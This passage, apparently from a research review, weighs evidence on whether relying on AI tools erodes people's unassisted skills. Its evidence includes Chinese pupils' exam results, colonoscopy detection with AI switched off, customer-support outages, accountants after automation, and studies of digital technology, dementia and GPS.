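| High-school entrance exam | At least two years after starting | −24% | 1.5 |
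| College entrance exam | All adopters | −7% | |
| College entrance exam | At least two years after starting | −18% | 1.3 |

Strömberg and colleagues give changes in scores as percentages of the average among pupils who had not yet started using AI, which they set to 100. A 20% fall is therefore 20 points on that scale, or 15 marks if the average had been 75 out of 100.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* opens by reporting that exam scores fell "by up to 24 percent". That figure applies only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years before the high-school entrance exam. The average adopter's scores fell 7%, or 5% to 6% using a second method that adjusts for earlier scores.

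The losses are very large. A fall of 1.4 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. This is partly because averaging over many subjects narrows the spread of scores, which makes a loss look larger in standard deviations. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, which would take a pupil from the middle to about the 20th percentile. In percentage terms, the mathematics loss was 22%, close to the 17% loss in the school experiment with a GPT-4 tutor.

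The average loss on monthly exams also depends on the method of averaging. It is 10% with the simple equation, applied to all the pupils at once, but 13% with the more careful method. The simple equation also uses pupils who started early as a comparison for those who started later. If the early starters' scores are still falling, the later starters' losses look smaller than they are.

### How far to trust the start dates and the comparison

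Strömberg and colleagues relied on pupils' memories of the month when they first used AI. Teachers told the pupils to look up the registration dates in their apps before answering, but the researchers could not check whether they did. Scores did not begin falling before the reported start, as they would have if pupils had often given too late a month. Giving too early a month would make the loss seem to build up more slowly. Some pupils may also have hidden their AI use from a survey that came through their teachers. Counting them as non-users would make the estimated loss too small if AI had lowered their scores too.

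Pupils who couldn't remember when they first used AI may have chosen the time their marks began to slip. Their marks would then appear to start falling at first use, even if AI wasn't the cause. Registration dates guard against this error only if pupils looked them up.

The monthly exams give strong evidence that future users and never-users had similar trends before adoption. Over the preceding ten months, their average scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2%. The groups were also similar in sex, family income and urban or rural background. This is surprising because users and non-users differ widely in most surveys, but pupils in one county are more alike than workers across a country.

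The entrance exams are harder to judge because pupils sit each only once. Strömberg and colleagues used the last monthly exam before adoption as the starting point and could not check for earlier trends. But among the grade 12 pupils, future users and never-users had almost identical results in the high-school entrance exam of June 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

The main published objection is that other events that coincide with AI adoption could affect the results. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, gives an example in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. Many Chinese parents migrate for work and leave their children behind, and those children's school results drop. If some children also turned to AI when a parent left, the effect of the absence would look like an effect of AI.

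Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events can't explain a loss of this size. Only five pupils who were not using AI saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months, even though most pupils were still non-users in 2022 and 2023 and some of their parents must have left too. Demombynes accepts this and thinks such events probably played a very minor role. A family crisis could still have lowered a pupil's scores by three or four points, adding to a larger effect of AI.

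AI users may also have affected their classmates, for example if teachers set easier exams as marks fell or if users with more free time distracted others. On county-wide exams, which used the same questions in every school, the loss was about 23%, so easier exams in some classes can't have made that figure much smaller or larger. Students who never used AI but had many classmates who did also did no worse than other never-users.

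### Outsourced homework

Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users. These pupils got high homework marks, about what a chatbot would be expected to get, but did badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues interpret this as outsourcing, in which pupils have AI do their homework, although the researchers did not observe any pupils doing so.

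AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, and got better homework marks. Their exam scores before AI had been close to average, so they were not simply the best pupils. The Decoder concludes that AI does damage mainly when it replaces independent thinking. That may be right, but Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal. After they started using AI, pupils chose how long to spend on homework, and those with watchful parents may have both worked longer and learned more.

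The same caution applies to hours of use. Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. AI may have caused the larger loss, but pupils who are falling behind also have more reason to ask for help, and the pupils reported their hours only once, at the end.

The time saved on homework can't easily explain the whole loss. Pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than listening in class because it makes pupils retrieve and apply what they know. Pupils who skip homework may also find the next lesson harder to follow, and may use AI for classwork that the records don't cover. The study didn't test these plausible explanations separately.

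Scores on the monthly exams, which cover recent lessons, reached their full decline within six months. Scores on the entrance exams, which cover several years of material, took about two years. This timing fits never-skilling better than deskilling. If pupils had quickly forgotten what they learned before they started using AI, their entrance-exam scores should have fallen sooner.

Losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%) and smallest in Chinese (9%). The top third of pupils lost 24% and the bottom third 16%, so AI narrowed the gap between them by hurting strong pupils more. The loss five months after pupils started using AI shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Pupils who had started in October 2022 showed a similar improvement, so the change isn't only due to different kinds of pupils taking up AI later. Pupils or teachers may have adapted.

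### Why American test scores show almost nothing

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) reports effects close to zero on test scores in American high schools in 2023 and 2024. The author had no record of which students used AI, so the study compared regions instead. People searched Google for ChatGPT much less during the summer holidays in both years, and the author treated a large drop in a region as a sign that many students there used it for schoolwork.

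The analysis accounts for each state's usual scores and for nationwide changes. Most of the estimates for high-school students were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were tiny, some positive and some negative. In tenth-grade English, for example, a term-time surplus ten percentage points higher was associated with 0.09 percentage points more students meeting the standard. Scores in grades 3 to 5 showed no link to the measure. That is reassuring because few children of that age used ChatGPT, so a link would have suggested that some other difference between regions was affecting scores.

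Large individual losses could still barely show up in such a comparison. In the Chinese county, Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average exam score by only 3.4% by June 2024, because few pupils had started using it. Losses are even harder to detect when comparing regions. If 40% of students used AI in one region and 30% in another, and every user lost 13%, the regional averages would differ by just 1.3%. A loss that was the same in every region would not show up at all, since the analysis removes anything that affects the whole country.

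The search measure is also indirect, because it captures the share of ChatGPT use that is for education, not the amount, and it includes university students. Errors like these push an estimate towards zero. In 2025 the summer dip disappeared, probably because personal use had grown so much, and the author left that year out of the main analysis. The study is therefore good evidence that regions with more schoolwork use did not fall noticeably behind, but weak evidence about individual heavy users. The author also suggests that students may catch up before important tests, or that the work they avoid taught them little. The Chinese entrance exams give some reason to doubt the first suggestion, because pupils there had a strong incentive to catch up.

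The pandemic complicates any comparison that starts before ChatGPT. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares grades in courses whose work AI can easily do with grades in other courses. A standard difference-in-differences estimate showed no effect. When the researchers allowed for different pandemic effects on the two groups of courses, the estimated gain ranged from 0.010 to 0.071, depending on how long they assumed those effects had lasted. They concluded that the evidence for an effect on average grades was not robust. Students may also have used AI for graded work, so even a clear rise in grades would not show that they had learned more.

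Comparing two kinds of task in the same subject can help with this problem. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a 2026 study by Rismanchian and colleagues of mathematics students before and after ChatGPT's release. On supervised exams, students got about 60% of word problems right, down from an implied two-thirds or so. Their scores did not fall on graphing problems, which were harder to give to a chatbot. Weaker schooling during the pandemic should have hurt scores on both kinds of problem. On unsupervised work, students got more word problems right than before, much like the Chinese pupils whose homework improved as their exam results got worse. The researchers could not confirm that the students had used AI.

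### What carries over to working adults

None of these studies tested how well working adults performed without AI before and after they started using it. The young professionals in the survey by Zhu and colleagues rated themselves, and the staff in the German pilot could use ChatGPT on the problems. Any conclusion about adults' abilities therefore has to be drawn by analogy from the results for pupils.

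The analogy with pupils is closest for people who are still learning their job. A trainee accountant who has Copilot prepare every reconciliation misses practice, much like a pupil who has Doubao solve equations. The analogy is weaker for an accountant with fifteen years' experience, who relies mostly on what she learned long ago. The slow decline in entrance-exam scores suggests that older learning can last for a while, but those exams also included new material, and results from two years of school are a poor guide to what happens over ten years of office work.

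Homework also differs from most work in that its main purpose is practice, while a claims report is useful to the insurer whoever wrote it. A worker who saves an hour on a report may spend it on something that teaches her more, such as a difficult case, but few pupils will replace homework with harder homework. On the other hand, the pupils had monthly exams to show them that something was wrong, and most kept outsourcing. Office workers rarely have such a test, and their finished work may be a poor measure of their skills. Among the Chinese AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks tended to do worst in exams.

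The loss was small in the first month after pupils started using AI and took about six months to reach its full size. Strömberg and colleagues think that pupils needed time to learn how to hand over their homework to AI, and that gaps in knowledge then built up. If workers adopt AI as gradually, a four-week workplace trial could end before most of the effect appears.

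## Workplace records from before and after AI arrived

Few employers test their staff without AI, but staff sometimes have to work without it because software crashes, a firm drops a product, or a clinic switches a tool off on certain days. If the employer records the same measure throughout, such as chats closed or growths found, the records from those days show how well staff do their ordinary work unassisted. Records from before the tool arrived provide the baseline that the panel studies of working adults lacked.

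### Polish colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the rate is one indicator of a doctor's skill.

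Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied the records of four Polish centres that introduced AI image-recognition software in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen. It isn't generative AI, so the results apply to ChatGPT or Copilot only by analogy. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

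The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Doctors therefore couldn't save the tool for difficult patients, so AI days and non-AI days in the same months are fairly comparable. The main result, however, compares non-AI examinations after the tool arrived with examinations from the three months before, and patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period.

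Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days with the tool off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The gap is 6.0 percentage points, and its uncertainty follows from the sizes of the two groups:

standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be very small or very large. The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the two periods.

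The rate fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, which is a relative fall of 21%. Some accounts call this a 6% fall, which would have left the rate at 26.7%. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, also wrote that performance "fell by 6·0%".

### What else could explain the fall

The later patients had a median age of 59, compared with 62 before, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Older patients and men have more adenomas, so the change in age would lower the detection rate and the change in sex would raise it. Age alone can't explain much of the six-point drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate that much. A three-year change in the median suggests a far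 smaller shift. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived. Starting from 28.4%, that implies a rate of about 21.5%.

Adjustment can account only for recorded differences between patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. The mix of patients may have changed during the study because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, but their total workload is unclear because the new patients partly replaced screening patients.

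The comparison is also limited because it sets autumn against winter in a single year. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists season, longer-term trends and changes in patients as possible explanations. Data from centres that never got the tool would have shown whether detection dropped that winter anyway. An American study that Calafiore describes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) included such a comparison. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' hospitals that received an AI tool, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 others. But those figures describe assisted performance, so they don't show what the doctors would have found alone.

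The fall in Poland also varied between centres. The rates below come from subtracting the earlier figures from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues give for each centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, tool off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
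| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9.5 percentage points to a rise of about half a point. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the two largest falls may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the centres with the highest rates had the largest falls. It is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, unless the combined rate for all four centres was unusually high that autumn by chance.

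A few doctors also account for much of the change. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues warn that most doctors did too few examinations for their individual results to be reliable.

Even on days with the tool on, detection was lower than before the tool arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 examinations, three points below the earlier rate and three points above the rate on non-AI days. Neither difference is statistically significant. Rates could have fallen on both kinds of day because the winter patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had become less vigilant and the tool only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and point out that it would affect randomised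 trials of these tools. If working with AI makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares the two kinds of day will exaggerate the benefit.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, the doctors may still have been as able as ever. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A doctor could reverse that change by deciding to look harder, but that wouldn't be enough if she had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like.

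Van de Sande and colleagues propose that AI may lead to "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, endoscopists may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or judging what they find. The records can't confirm this because they don't include how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before AI arrived (0.062) as after (0.063). Their ability to find them does not seem to have changed, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

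The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten their skills in so short a time. They had the tool for about three months and still practised without it every week, as it was off for nearly half of the examinations that the researchers counted. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this argument to dismiss ordinary drift as an explanation, but it counts equally against a rapid loss of skill. A change in attention could happen much faster.

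Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to three letters, including one from van de Sande and colleagues. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Norwegian researchers, again including Mori, later followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp judged by eye to be at least 5 mm.

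| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps while they had it. After it was removed, they seemed to keep some of the gain, but the two doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 9% of the examinations in that phase, down from 28%. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, almost none of the gain remained (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). That figure isn't adjusted for differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which tend to raise detection. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

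The result weakens the case for deskilling but doesn't directly contradict the Polish result. For the experienced Norwegians, the simple change from before AI to after its removal was a fall of 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7. The smallest fall in the Polish interval is about 1.5 points. A loss of two to four points would therefore be compatible with both studies, as far as their different measures can be compared. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more would also miss a loss limited to smaller growths.

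Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results might differ because they tested doctors after the tool was gone entirely, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with it and days without. Relying on AI may reduce attention only while the tool is available, and the effect may fade afterward.

A Japanese study gives some reason to doubt this. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half the endoscopy rooms at one centre and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change. If doctors moved between the rooms, they were alternating much as the Polish doctors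 did. But doctors also gain experience over three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that this could hide a loss of skill. The same problem affects their own trainees, who did their final examinations an average of 17 months after their first.

Reviews disagree partly because they cover different studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence on doctors' skills after AI was introduced. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also covers a trial that found neither a gain nor a loss in skill, and calls the evidence inconsistent.

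### Customer support when the assistant went down

The best workplace evidence on generative AI and unassisted performance comes from times when the AI software failed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) uses records on 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The company had introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

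The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people could train the agents. Members of the same team therefore got it at different times, which suits a difference-in-differences analysis. Allowing only for time and location, agents with the assistant solved 24% more problems an hour. Compared with their own earlier records, and allowing for growing experience, agents solved 15% more, rising from about 2.0 problems an hour to 2.3. Part of the 24% gap came from selection, since agents who later got the assistant were already solving 2.0 problems an hour before it arrived, against 1.7 for those who never got it.

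The less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. These results all describe work done with the assistant, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at what happened when it stopped working to learn whether the agents themselves had improved.

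The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. In one, on 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take. Normally about 30% to 40% of chats received no suggestions, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during major outages with the length of chats before the agents first used the assistant.

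Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before when the assistant was running, and about 15% to 25% shorter during outages. An average chat had lasted 43 minutes, so agents were finishing roughly 6 to 11 minutes sooner without the assistant's help. The estimated gain in speed was at least as large without the assistant as with it, although summaries, including the one by Riva and colleagues, often report that agents kept part of their gain. The outage estimates are noisy, so the safer conclusion is that agents kept much of the gain.

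The timing of the gains suggests that agents learned from the assistant. Those who lost it in an outage a month after getting it were hardly faster than they had been originally, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start also sped up during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. They also note that a manager's weekly coaching session could cover only a few of an agent's chats, whereas the assistant gave advice while the agent worked.

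### Why outages make a good test, and where they fall short

An outage resembles an experiment because the agents don't choose when it happens. If an engineer's botched test causes it, for example, the timing has nothing to do with who is tired or who has the hardest customers that morning. Agents can't prepare for an outage as they might for an announced exam, and they are doing real work when it happens. It also affects people who would never volunteer for a study. Some outages affect only agents who logged in after the crash or were connected to a particular server.

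Whatever caused an outage could still have affected the chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that customers may have had different problems during outages, and simpler problems would make the agents look faster. Heavy load on the system could also bring down the assistant on days when agents are rushing. Chat length was the only outcome they could measure this closely, and a short chat may mean that the agent solved the problem quickly or that the customer gave up.

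An hour-long outage shows what people can do without the AI assistant, using whatever else they have at hand. An agent who had saved the assistant's best replies could paste them in while the system was down. Her employer would benefit just as much, but her speed would overstate how much she had learned. A brief outage also can't show how people would cope over a month, when rarer problems come up and the extra effort of an emergency wears off.

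The agents also kept doing some of their work unaided. Even on a normal day, the assistant made no suggestion in about a third of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they did get. They relied on AI much less than people would in an office where a chatbot writes every first draft. The most skilled agents followed more of the advice over time, although it slightly lowered the quality of their work. The outage results do not show whether these agents lost any skill as a result.

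### Accountants after a decade of automation

Outages and AI-free days show how people manage without a tool they have had for months. The accountants Lenharo mentions, who had forgotten routine parts of their work, had relied on their software for more than ten years. Their case comes from a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues. While the software ran, neither the accountants nor their managers had much reason to ask who could still do the work by hand, and they noticed the loss only when the firm stopped using it.

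The case is good evidence that experienced office workers can lose a skill they no longer use. It's weaker evidence about how much they lose or how fast, because nobody had tested these accountants before the software arrived. Some staff will also have left over the ten years, and their replacements may never have learned the manual procedure, which is called never-skilling. A firm that wanted the skill back would have to teach it from scratch to anyone who had never learned it, while the older staff might need only a reminder.

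### Why the results differ

| Case | Who | What the tool did | Time with it | Work without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Agents from new to highly skilled | Suggested replies and documents | Months | Shorter chats than before AI |
| Polish colonoscopy | 19 experienced doctors | Marked suspected growths | About three months | Detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norwegian colonoscopy | 7 less experienced and 6 experienced doctors | Marked suspected growths | About 70 to 310 examinations each | No significant change |
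| Accounting | Accountants at one firm | Carried out routine steps | More than ten years | Several routine tasks forgotten |

Experience explains some of this. A new support agent has a lot to learn and few skills to lose, while an endoscopist with 27 years of experience can hardly improve by watching software do what she already does. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later results for trainees who learned with AI than for those who trained conventionally, but they compared only six endoscopists. Beginners don't always gain more, though, since in the patent-lawyer experiment it was the senior lawyers who improved at unassisted work.

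The kind of help probably matters more. The support assistant gave agents usable answers, and they could see how customers responded to the ones they sent. After doing this many times, an agent could remember which questions had uncovered a fault. A box around a growth shows a doctor where to look this time but teaches her little about how to search the next patient's bowel, and it may encourage her to wait for the box. The accounting software did the steps itself, so the accountants had neither an example to copy nor any practice. Generative AI can work in all three ways. Someone who studies ChatGPT's corrections to her email is more like the support agents, and someone who has it reconcile the accounts every month is more like the accountants.

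The workers in these cases used their tools for very different lengths of time, which alone could explain much of the difference in results. A few months are long enough to pick up better phrases or become less watchful, but probably too short for an expert to forget a procedure she has followed for decades. The support agents' records cover far less time than the accountants had spent with their software when their loss of skill came to light. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so no office has yet used it for half as long as the accountants used their software.

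## Everyday use outside work and the evidence from earlier digital tools

Most ChatGPT conversations are unrelated to work, and the non-work share has been growing. Employers' records therefore can't show how these conversations affect people's skills.

### What people use chatbots for at home

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing make up nearly 80% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chatterji and colleagues classified. Practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with a school subject, accounts for about 29%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Information-seeking grew from 14% to 24%. The same three topics were still the most common in 2026, when ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

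OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, and "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. Outside work, asking is the largest category. People who ask a question still have to use the answer themselves, so everyday use may replace less practice than office use does. But someone who asks which of two flats to rent may be leaving the whole decision to ChatGPT, and OpenAI would probably still count the message as asking.

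Asking AI for practical guidance could affect how well people plan and solve everyday problems, such as working out a budget or adapting a recipe. Using it to look things up could affect how much they remember and how well they compare sources, and using it for writing help could affect their ability to compose a difficult letter. Each use could also teach them something, but the usage figures don't measure how often that happens.

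*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) tracked the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households mostly used ChatGPT around productive activities, such as education, job hunting and research. To estimate its effect, the researchers predicted which households would adopt ChatGPT from how much their 2021 browsing overlapped with what it can do. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so using it can't have influenced that browsing.

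Adopting ChatGPT did not change the time people spent on productive online tasks, but it raised the leisure share of their browsing by about 30 percentage points. Blank and colleagues infer, using a model, that productive tasks became about twice as efficient. These results give little support to the hope that people will put the effort they save into harder tasks. However, the data cover only home computers, so they would not include a free hour spent building a bookcase or reading on a phone. The researchers also didn't test anyone's abilities.

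### The missing long-term tests

No published study appears to have tested adults' unassisted abilities before and after several years of everyday chatbot use. In an October 2026 review, Riva and colleagues call for long-term field studies on whether gains from AI last, fade or reverse. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also describes the long-term evidence as limited and treats irreversible decline as an open question. It cites a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay-writing sessions over four months. Four months is long for a laboratory study, but the sessions total only an hour of writing, which is very little compared with daily use.

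Some much larger studies have measured other outcomes instead of thinking ability. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, daily AI users aged 45 to 64 had 50% greater odds of reporting at least moderate depression.

Many studies of ageing already test the same people's memory and reasoning every year or two, so they could help show whether chatbots affect thinking, but too few older people may use chatbots enough for an effect to show. In *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, a British survey, 40 of 286 participants (14%) used generative AI, most of them less than once a month. The share was almost the same among older adults in general and among people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. In the United States, *Artificial Intelligence Use and Views* (Solway, Brewer and colleagues,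 2025) found that 55% of adults aged 50 and over had used AI that they speak or type to. This higher figure includes voice assistants and counts anyone who had ever tried this kind of AI.

Researchers have tested conversational AI as a treatment for people with dementia or at risk of it. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* reviews five randomised trials that measured cognition. In one, with 66 participants, people who used a social robot gained 3.9 points on a standard test, while the comparison group hardly changed. In another, memory training led by a robot did no better than usual care. Researchers designed these programmes to exercise people's minds, so the results are weak evidence about everyday uses such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

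### Computers, phones and ageing

Computers, smartphones and the internet have been around long enough for researchers to follow their users for years. Some people feared that relying on them would cause "digital dementia", a gradual loss of mental ability. Benge and Scullin's *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026) summarises their 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies. These covered 411,430 adults aged 50 and over, whose average age was 69 at the start of the studies.

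HealthDay's *Digital technology linked to lower rates of cognitive decline* (2025) reports that technology users had lower odds of cognitive impairment than non-users (odds ratio 0.42). At any point during the follow-up, their rate of cognitive decline was also about 26% lower (hazard ratio 0.74).

Baylor Magazine's *Technology Use and Reduced Risk for Dementia* (2025), from Scullin's university, describes the first result as a 58% lower risk, but the 58% refers to odds. If 30% of non-users were impaired, their odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Users' odds would be 58% lower, or 0.18, which is a risk of about 15%. That is half the risk of non-users, still a large difference.

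### Do healthier people simply use more technology?

Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults* raises the possibility that people with failing memories give up their computers or never buy one, and quotes Benge's own caution that "correlation is not causation". According to The Atlanta Voice's *Technology use lowers cognitive decline risks*, 37 of the 57 studies were cross-sectional, and the other 20 followed people for about six years on average.

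A modest amount of undetected illness could produce the long-term result even if technology itself had no effect. Suppose that 30% of non-users and 10% of users have early brain disease that nobody has noticed, and that the disease raises the risk of decline over six years from 10% to 30%. Then 16% of non-users would decline (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10%), compared with 12% of users (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10%). The ratio is 0.75, almost exactly what the meta-analysis found.

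Benge and Scullin report that the link remained after adjusting for education, socioeconomic status, health and mentally stimulating activities. But only 15 studies controlled for socioeconomic status, 22 for health and 12 for social support. Scientific American more cautiously reports that none of these factors could explain the result "in isolation". Several of them together might explain more.

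Some long-term studies deal with selection more directly. Cho (2023), in *Internet usage and the prospective risk of dementia*, followed a nationally representative sample of older Americans for a median of 7.9 years and up to 17.1. Cho expected healthier people to be more likely to use the internet, so gave more weight to people whose internet use was unusual for their background, such as graduates who stayed offline. This makes users and non-users more alike, but only in the recorded characteristics. *The Associations Between Digital Exclusion and Physical or Cognitive Function* combines Cho's result with one from another long-term study and finds that people without digital access or skills developed dementia at about 1.8 times the rate of others.

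Cho also analysed only people with no signs of cognitive change at the start. This excludes anyone who was already struggling with a computer, but not everyone with early disease. Scientific American describes a 1988 study that found Alzheimer's-like brain changes in people who had never had symptoms. Such people might already be a little less inclined to learn new software.

Following changes in people's technology use is another way to reduce the influence of lasting differences between them. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* found that older Americans who stopped shopping online then lost memory faster. Those who started shopping, banking, refilling prescriptions, using social media or looking up health information online had a slower decline in orientation, such as knowing today's date. The estimates were similar for all five activities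 and identical for shopping and banking. Going online could have slowed the decline, but good health or a relative's help with setting up accounts could also explain the results. People may also stop shopping online because their memory is already failing.

*Longitudinal Association of Digital Health Technology Use With Dementia in Older Adults* (Peng, Luo and Liu, 2024) compared 4,002 people's use of online health services in one year with their dementia status in a later year. People who had used the services were less likely to have possible or probable dementia. Measuring use before dementia status helps show which came first, but dementia develops over many years, so with only a short gap between the two measurements, early symptoms could easily have affected use.

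Selection could therefore account for all of the apparent benefit. It seems less likely to have hidden a large harm, since none of the 136 papers that Benge and Scullin reviewed linked technology use to a higher risk of impairment. Scullin called this consistency "really quite rare", but it is less reassuring than it sounds because healthier people probably used more technology in nearly all of the studies, which would bias the results in the same direction.

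Dementia and general impairment are also very broad outcomes. Someone might lose the ability to spell or do long division without the loss showing up on a screening test. And the people in these studies had learned to read maps, write letters and remember phone numbers long before they owned a smartphone, so their results are relevant to deskilling in later life, but not to never-skilling among people who grow up with a tool.

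### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Research on satellite navigation (GPS) concerns a single ability, which makes it a closer test of what happens when people stop practising. In a driving-simulator experiment described in *Smartphones and Cognition*, half the drivers studied a map for as long as they liked before setting off, while the rest saw it for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. The researchers then tested how well the drivers knew the route. Across several studies of this kind, people who follow GPS learn less about a route than people who use a map or no aid. This finding covers only what people learned on one journey, and their ability to navigate the next may be unchanged.

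In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a lasting effect of GPS use. They asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, how many hours they had used GPS in their lives, then tested them in virtual mazes without it. In one maze, participants learned which path in each pair led to an object, and then faced the same paths in new pairs. Participants who knew where the object lay in relation to the mountains could still find it, but those who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids could not.

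Drivers with more GPS experience drew poorer maps of the second maze (a correlation of −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. With 50 participants, the usual test for statistical significance requires a correlation of about −0.28, but Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the expected direction and have a lower threshold.

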